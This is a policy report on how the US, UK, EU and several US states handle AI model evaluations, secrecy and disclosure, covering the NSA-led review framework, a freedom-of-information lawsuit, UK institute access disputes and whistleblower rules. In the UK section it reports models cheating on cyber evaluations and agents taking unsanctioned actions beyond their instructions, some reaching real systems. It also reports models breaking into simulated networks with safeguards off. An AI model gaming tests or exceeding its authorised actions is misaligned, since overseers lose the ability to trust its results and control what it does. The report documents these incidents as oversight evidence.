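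The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the final decision on the threshold. The director must first consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. NIST is consulted on the design of the system but is not listed among those consulted on the threshold, and the order never mentions CAISI. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's commentary, interprets the passage as also letting the director designate individual models. It contrasts the secret benchmark with the public criteria in European law. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as NIST.

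If a developer truthfully announced that its model was not covered, readers wouldn't know how close the model had come to the secret threshold or whether the threshold was sensible.

Under the voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to help secure critical infrastructure. The 30-day period may end well before the public release. For example, a developer planning to release a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November could give it to the government on 1 September. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and non-disclosure requirements, which protect developers' secrets but could also prevent officials from publishing their findings.

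CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public knows that the government reviewed OpenAI's Astra because Sam Altman mentioned it in an interview.

The order also states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. But this clause covers only that section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing to obtain the new system's rules, describes a worldwide suspension within ninety minutes. The government then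 restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners it did not name, before lifting all the controls on 30 June. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework knows that the government has such powers, and may feel that refusing would be risky.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the framework could miss dangers if major developers declined to join, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review period was too short. Outsiders can't check for the first two problems because they don't know who has joined or how the NSA defines a covered model.

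### The June halt

Soon after Trump signed the order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by the Hindustan Times, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. In her quoted reply, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. CAISI continued to test models and share its work within the government.

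The unnamed sources described the halt mainly as a struggle over who controls testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to have a bigger role in evaluations. Some officials suspected Cairncross and his allies of wanting more control, and some were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Nobody in the story claimed that the White House was trying to suppress a particular result. The halt doesn't look like a favour to developers either, since OpenAI and other companies had urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power.

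The White House had already intervened at CAISI that spring. According to the same sources, its officials ordered the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI removed until the executive order was ready. In April, the White House had forced out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna identified him as Collin Burns and wrote that he had been in the job for four days (Khanna, 2026). Some officials linked his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

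CAISI may have published less for a time before it stopped altogether. In August, Khanna complained that it had recently stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in the accompanying press release, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), that this subject was missing from the centre's "latest" work, which may mean that CAISI was still publishing something. By November, AP reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

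### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the start of August but didn't publish it. On 3 August, an unnamed official told reporters that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, according to Fortune (2026), Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a meeting in Washington to review the current draft. Some of the companies whose models the government would be testing had therefore seen the unpublished rules.

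The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which can withhold them only under specific exemptions. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated 7 August, went to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the companies involved and its legal authority, and for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had launched under the same order. Protect Democracy asked for a quick response because the agencies were already making decisions under the new rules.

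On 17 August, the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy appealed the next day. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not reply within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to speed up a request. The science office asked the group to submit its request by another route, and the group did so on 25 August.

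Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal court in Washington on 1 September. It asked the court to make them finish searching for records by 15 September and produce them by 30 September, along with a Vaughn index, a list explaining each record they withheld. The group explicitly excluded the classified benchmark and thresholds, and it did not ask for test results. If it wins, the public will therefore learn how the government reviews models and on what authority, but not the results of those reviews.

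The first records came quickly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages from the science office, almost entirely redacted. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

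On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court, in which Protect Democracy dropped its request for lists of the companies taking part. It still wanted the framework's text, the terms given to companies that join GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement made that month.

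The cyber director's office sent the refusal on behalf of all four agencies in a letter dated 30 October. The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Protect Democracy posted the letter and its index online. The table follows the description in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site that covers AI lawsuits.

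| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (internal deliberations and legal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

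The national security claim for the framework is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, and the official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been imprecise, or someone may have classified the document later, which US rules allow even after a request arrives. If only some passages are classified, the government would normally have to release the rest, but according to the letter, no part can reasonably be separated.

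Exemption 5 protects advice and drafts so that officials can argue freely before deciding. The exemption fits the framework poorly if the seven pages are the final version, as the White House's statement suggests, and better if they are a draft. Fortune reported that the companies were reviewing a draft on 4 August, but by showing them the document, officials weakened their argument that it was internal.

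The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for the third exemption. The act protects cyber-threat information that companies share with the government, so it seems a strange basis for withholding rules the government wrote itself.

The case for withholding the names of trusted partners is more reasonable. The government argues that the names come from confidential customer lists, which a developer would want to hide from competitors. A utility might also become a target if hackers learned that it had early access to a powerful model. However, the names would let outsiders check whether the government had favoured certain companies, which is one of Protect Democracy's main concerns. Publishing the number of partners in each industry would allow a limited check without identifying them.

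The earliest of the 28 records in the index is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework, so the government was choosing who could use a model before its release while it was still writing the rules.

Governments routinely keep documents like the draft executive order private, especially since this one includes discussions with the government's lawyers. But it is the only record that the government identified as covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. A purely voluntary programme may not need much legal authority. Without an official explanation, though, the public can't tell which law the administration thinks would let it go further. The index lists no document setting out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

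As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

### Informal reporting to the White House

Two days later, AP reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which AP did not identify. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions and wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about CAISI, but said that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, a new body led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton.

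Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others told AP that closer ties to Trump might give the centre more influence and money, which it badly needs. Both could happen. The arrangement is worrying mainly because it is informal and the centre no longer publishes its reports. Outsiders could compare published reports with other tests of the same models and might notice suspicious changes, but they cannot do this with findings that go only to the White House.

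### How much secrecy the tests need

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation process should stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. This argument is strongest for the test tasks, because they might show a hostile state which attack methods American agencies can detect. A developer that saw the tasks could also train its model to stay just below the threshold and avoid the review. The exact threshold might also help a developer do this, but it would be much less useful without the tasks.

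Another argument for secrecy, made by Semafor, is that early access gives the government a head start in cyberattack and cyberdefence. An agency that finds a new way into foreign networks will want to keep it secret, and one that finds a weakness in American hospitals will want to fix it before others learn of it. But Semafor also considered the secrecy a poor way to inspire confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. Its columnist doubted that the government was hiding much, because the science of AI safety is so immature that there "isn't a ball to hide yet". That would make the secrecy less sinister but also harder to justify, because an adversary would gain little from reading the framework, while developers and researchers could help improve it if they could read it.

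More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urged the White House in a letter of 9 September to publish the framework. They praised the administration's efforts on AI but argued that the review process must be public. Protect Democracy gives the fullest account of the harm that secrecy could do. It argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, that companies left out of early access can't find out why, and that researchers trying to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face don't know whether the government tests for that behaviour. The group points out that OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research all published detailed reports within about six weeks of that attack. OpenAI had good reasons to be embarrassed, but it still told the public more about the attack than the government has about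 its routine procedures.

Five senators also raised a commercial objection in a letter of 3 August, which MeriTalk covers in *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that foreign customers might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off their access to American ones. The senators cited no customers who had switched, but the suspension of Anthropic's models in June gives foreign customers a reason to worry.

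The arguments for secrecy justify withholding much less than the administration has. None of them is a reason to hide how long a review lasts, who conducts it or what a developer agrees to. They are also weak grounds for stopping CAISI's reports. Officials in two administrations had let CAISI publish assessments, so they evidently thought it could describe a model's abilities without revealing anything too dangerous. A short delay while companies repaired their software would have addressed the concern about hospitals.

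### What members of Congress want

At least one Republican was asking about the missing reports in June, though AP dates Congress's questions to August. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina raised the reports of the halt in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Budd, 2026). His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), presented publication as a way to maintain America's competitive edge.

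The five Senate Democrats asked for an answer within 30 days, with any classified material in a separate annex. This format would have let the administration explain its policy publicly without revealing the benchmark. The senators also argued that the country ultimately needs a public framework in law, which would be harder for a president to change.

Congress could also strengthen CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would authorise $100 million for the centre, ten times its current annual budget. The draft has little chance of passing this Congress, largely because most Democrats object to how far it would override state laws. In late June, lawmakers tried to add more funding for CAISI to a separate bill, but a procedural rule blocked their amendments. More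 money would pay for better tests but would not by itself give CAISI permission to publish them.

Senator Mark Warner, one of the five Democrats, has proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Developers could no longer decline to take part. But the NSA would still conduct the reviews, and unless the law also required it to publish its findings, the public could remain as uninformed as it is now.

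## The British institute and the sharing of results between governments

UK AISI kept publishing results for named American models after CAISI stopped. It could do so only because American developers had given it access to the models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of these developers to hold back their newest models until US agencies had tested them, and the institute lost its early access for 17 days.

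### How AISI gets models and what it keeps private

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain that it relies on developers' goodwill and that Parliament would have to pass a law to change this. Under this voluntary system, AISI had still tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after, according to a minister's answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

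The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that tries to defeat developers' safeguards. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists two purposes for the team's work, helping governments understand the risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. It does not list informing the public. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. Since these flaws have been fixed, AISI could publish a count for each company at little risk, which would help customers compare the companies.

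The government also declines to say which models AISI is testing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So when AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it had access to it.

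### Three ways a British result reaches the public

| Where the result appears | What a reader can learn | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI report on a named model | What that model can do and how AISI tested it | AISI |
| AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* | How quickly models are improving in general, without the names of the models | AISI |
| A developer's model report | The part of AISI's findings that the developer chose to include | The developer |

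AISI's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview is an example of the first kind. AISI tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. AISI also tested it on the 32-step network attack, called The Last Ones, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

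The average is useful because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. AISI also reported that the model's performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so readers know that the scores are lower bounds.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which involves the computers that run industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned readers not to take much comfort from this, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial part. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

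When a report names the model tested, readers can take precautions with that model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by 16 April the British government had written to business leaders about AI cyber threats, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), which cites AISI's finding that the model was far better at cyberattacks than any it had previously tested. If AISI had reported only that the best models' success rate on expert challenges had risen from zero to 73% in a year, ministers could still have planned for more attacks, but a bank with early access to Mythos Preview would not have known that the finding applied to its own new tool. A developer may, however, be more willing to provide a model for testing if the report will not identify it.

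Readers learn least when a finding appears only in the developer's model report. A developer that summarises AISI's work in a paragraph can leave out, for example, how little time the institute had. Unless AISI publishes its own account, outsiders cannot compare the summary with what the institute told the company.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published findings that embarrassed developers and, to some extent, itself. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It then disclosed that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had exceeded their instructions during its own tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Some agents reached real systems, though AISI found no resulting harm.

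### The access dispute of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved American organisations, which did not include AISI. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time that a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold it, but they had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times story. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper, but it had said the week before that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

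AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about the matter that month to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs Parliament's Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes another passage, in which he wrote that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

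That wording is careful, because a range of models can leave out an important one, and Anthropic had presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity. But de Zoete still told Parliament more than the government's usual policy would have allowed, by naming one model that AISI had tested early and confirming that AISI had not received another. The committee had found the institute hard to reach. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond properly to a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when members were away.

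On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. The head of that White House office had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to the Greek news report *ΗΠΑ*, published by Reporter.gr. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

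The official's claim does not quite contradict AISI's early tests of Astra, because US agencies may have tested Astra first and still left AISI enough time before the public release. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the policy already existed then, it did not prevent AISI from getting early access. The change in September may have been in how long AISI had to wait.

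The wish to secure American systems first is a better reason for a short delay in sharing results with Britain than for an open-ended one. A model that can attack American software can usually attack British software too, so British defenders need the same warning.

After the June export controls, companies had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. In June, the US government had wanted Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, even those who lived in the United States and worked for the company, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

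A government institute that depends on voluntary access can therefore lose its evidence before anyone has to decide whether to publish it. In June the White House had to tell CAISI to keep quiet about results it already had. It didn't need to tell AISI the same, because an institute without the model has no results to publish, leak or release under a freedom of information law. The British government also loses the private warning it would have received even if AISI had published nothing.

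AISI can still test a model once it is public, but the safeguards will be in place unless the developer agrees to remove them, and it will be too late to fix flaws before release. AISI could not use public access to test a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners.

### After access returned

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the American reversal. The announcement did not name every model, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether AISI had finally received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the arrangement would last,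 Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

On 1 December, AISI used its restored position to publish its most alarming cyber result so far. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than The Last Ones. Zero Energy's designers had not planted any route in. AISI told the models to take control of the company's research systems and gave them no other guidance. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

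AISI published a long list of reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a mistake in setting up a router had given the models an easier start than intended. But AISI also thought that bigger budgets or a human guiding the model might have produced even stronger results. The count covers only "completed" runs, so it leaves out any that crashed or ended early.

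The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as believing that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". AISI had just called its findings a floor rather than a ceiling, so it probably meant that its tests had not brought out everything the models could do, though out of context the quote sounds like an admission that the institute was hiding something. AISI plans to run the test on other companies' models. Until it publishes those results, readers can't conclude that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's or Google's.

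British ministers can also decide when the institute's advice becomes public. On 29 November AISI sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter about the growing risks from AI (AI Security Institute, 2026). He asked for its publication the next day, while he was appearing before a parliamentary committee (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI's judgment that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter supported Burnham's case for making AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but a prime minister with different plans could have kept it private.

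A law requiring companies to submit their models would strengthen AISI's position, and Narayan has not ruled one out. But if Britain required a test that the US government forbade, an American company might not release the model in Britain, and AISI would still have nothing to test.

### What governments share with each other

If governments shared their test results, one that lacked access to a model could rely on another's findings. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and access to models, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports that AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that year and passed the results to its American counterpart. The two institutes also planned to give developers joint feedback. By September 2026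 the White House was asking companies to withhold models from AISI, so the agreement had evidently not given it a dependable right to see them.

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to AISI, and governments have linked them in an international network. The network's joint exercises have dealt mainly with methods, such as how to test an AI agent consistently in different languages. This helps smaller institutes run better tests, but it doesn't give them access to unreleased models or another country's confidential findings. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, a workshop summary from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists classified material and information-sharing among the questions that such institutes face. A government that received a secret result from an ally would usually have to keep it secret too, so sharing between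 governments may leave the public no better informed.

China's official and state-backed bodies have also published some results. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released a technical report on severe risks from recent models, using "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable danger. The laboratory concluded that no model had crossed a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. This is more informative than what many developers disclose. The Chinese authorities may also run secret tests, as the American ones do, so a shortage of official figures doesn't show that the government knows little.

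Outsiders can check Chinese models more easily than American ones because many Chinese developers release the weights. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can download such a model and publish its findings without anyone's permission. In July 2026 it reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If AISI lost its early access again, it could expect to measure similar abilities in a downloadable model some months later, when attackers could download it too.

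## What disclosure laws require and what they let companies keep back

AISI and CAISI test models under agreements that a developer or the White House can end, whereas a law is harder to escape. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information from AI developers and to fine them. The European rules give the regulator almost everything but guarantee the public little. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, but state officials see little more than the public does.

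### Four sets of rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how to do this. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed it. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

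The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish risk results. A "catastrophic risk" is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

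| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Company filings January 2027; safety frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Who reports risk results | Developers of the most advanced models | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| What the public gets | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Safety framework; summary of risk results at release | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
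| What the regulator gets | Full report by release | Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | As in California | As in California, plus the redacted audit report |
| What the developer may remove | From the public summary: sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. From the regulator's copy: only what national security law requires | Material that endangers trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws protect | As in California | As in California |
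| Who must see the unredacted version | The EU's AI Office | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | The auditor |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

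In all three states, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What the European regulator sees

A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, a detailed report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report must contain much more than the ones developers publish, including all evaluation results relevant to the model's severe risks, along with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with human scores. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited. The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so it can't simply choose five attempts in which the model failed. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

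A company that needs more time can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim version straight away, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It normally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories promise to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce severe risks, and they don't have to mark what they have removed. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. AI Office staff can't simply release the full report, because Article 78 of the Act requires them to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

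A good argument for this arrangement is that developers have less reason to write vaguely if they know their reports will stay with the AI Office, and officials can question verdicts that outsiders would have to take on trust. But this helps only if the office has enough skilled staff to challenge the reports, and outsiders can't easily tell how well it does so.

### What the states make developers publish

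*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers releasing a new model to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and to disclose how involved outside evaluators were. They can do this in an ordinary model report. The law doesn't define "summary", so a sentence stating that the model stayed below its threshold might be enough. The requirement covers only assessments made under the developer's own safety framework, so a company may be able to withhold the result of a test that its framework leaves out. Breaking its own framework is also a violation, which gives a company a reason to promise little in it.

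A developer that redacts its report must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the full text for five years but doesn't have to show it to anyone. The state's Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason for suspicion.

California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban may matter more than the duty to summarise, because it could apply to a report that is accurate in every sentence but misleads by omission, such as one that gives only the model's score with safeguards on.

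Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. A developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. In New York, officials must agree to the change.

New York's law is otherwise nearly the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an article by the law firm Wiley. Under the rewritten text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports. The office can also consider new reporting or publication requirements, so it might not need another law to require, for example, scores with and without safeguards.

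### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act, plus any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on company premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state.

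The Illinois law is the only American AI law that requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026), though Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, but doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. An auditor might discover that a published summary left out a test result, but wouldn't have to repeat the test or find out whether better elicitation would have raised the score.

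The Act doesn't entitle state officials to an unredacted audit report, even on request. It does exempt any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. Officials who don't will know less than the private firm that the developer pays to conduct the state-required audit.

### A dangerous biological result in 2028

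Suppose a developer is subject to all three state laws and has signed the European Code. It finishes testing a model on 1 March 2028. Without safeguards, the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The developer adds safeguards and releases the model on 1 June.

In March, the incident rules don't require the developer to tell anyone. A worrying test result is not a "critical safety incident" under the state laws, because that term covers only actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The European deadlines likewise apply to events such as deaths and serious cyber breaches. State officials might get some indication from the next confidential summary, but it covers only risks from the developer's own use of the model, and the main danger here comes from customers.

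On 1 June, the AI Office should receive the score, the method, the sample outputs and the developer's argument that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. If the developer gets an extension, the full results could arrive about three weeks later. The public should get a summary on the developer's website on the day of release. An honest summary would disclose that the model without safeguards crossed the biological threshold and explain what the developer did about it.

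The developer could probably redact the tasks and the method. It might also try to redact the finding itself, citing public safety. The state laws allow only "necessary" redactions, and it is unclear whether those can include the finding. Readers would at least learn that the developer had removed something, and roughly why.

A developer could also argue that the result doesn't concern a catastrophic risk, because the state laws exclude information a model provides if it is publicly available in substantially similar form from another source. This argument would be plausible if the model recited textbook facts, but much weaker if it helped users solve practical problems in their own laboratory.

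The auditor would probably be the last to learn the result. If the annual audit took place in November, the auditor could compare the internal score with the published summary and report any material failure to comply. The public might read a redacted account in December, nine months after the test and six months after the release.

If the developer cancelled the release and kept the model for its own staff, most of these disclosures would never happen, and an employee might be the only person able to reveal the result outside the company. The state laws require the public report only when a developer deploys a model, and the Code requires the European report when a signatory puts a model on the market. Giving the model to a few selected customers would probably count as deployment in the three states, because their laws exempt only access intended mainly for developing or testing the model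 or, in Illinois, researching it.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This group probably includes the person who ran the biological test, but perhaps not an engineer who saw the score in a meeting. Employees outside the group can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

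A protected employee can report information to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The developer can't forbid such a report by contract or punish the employee for making it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that Californian employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

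SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who gives a dangerous evaluation result to a journalist. The Attorney General can pass an employee's report to other parts of the state or federal government, but the report is exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the Attorney General must also send lawmakers and the governor an annual summary of these reports that doesn't identify anyone. An employee can therefore report a dangerous result without the public hearing of it.

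Illinois has similar protections and adds its emergency management agency to the list of permitted recipients. Like California's SB 53, it requires each large developer to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) wrongly describes this requirement as going beyond California's law. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there must rely on general employment law. None of the three laws protects outside evaluators, who depend on the terms of their contracts.

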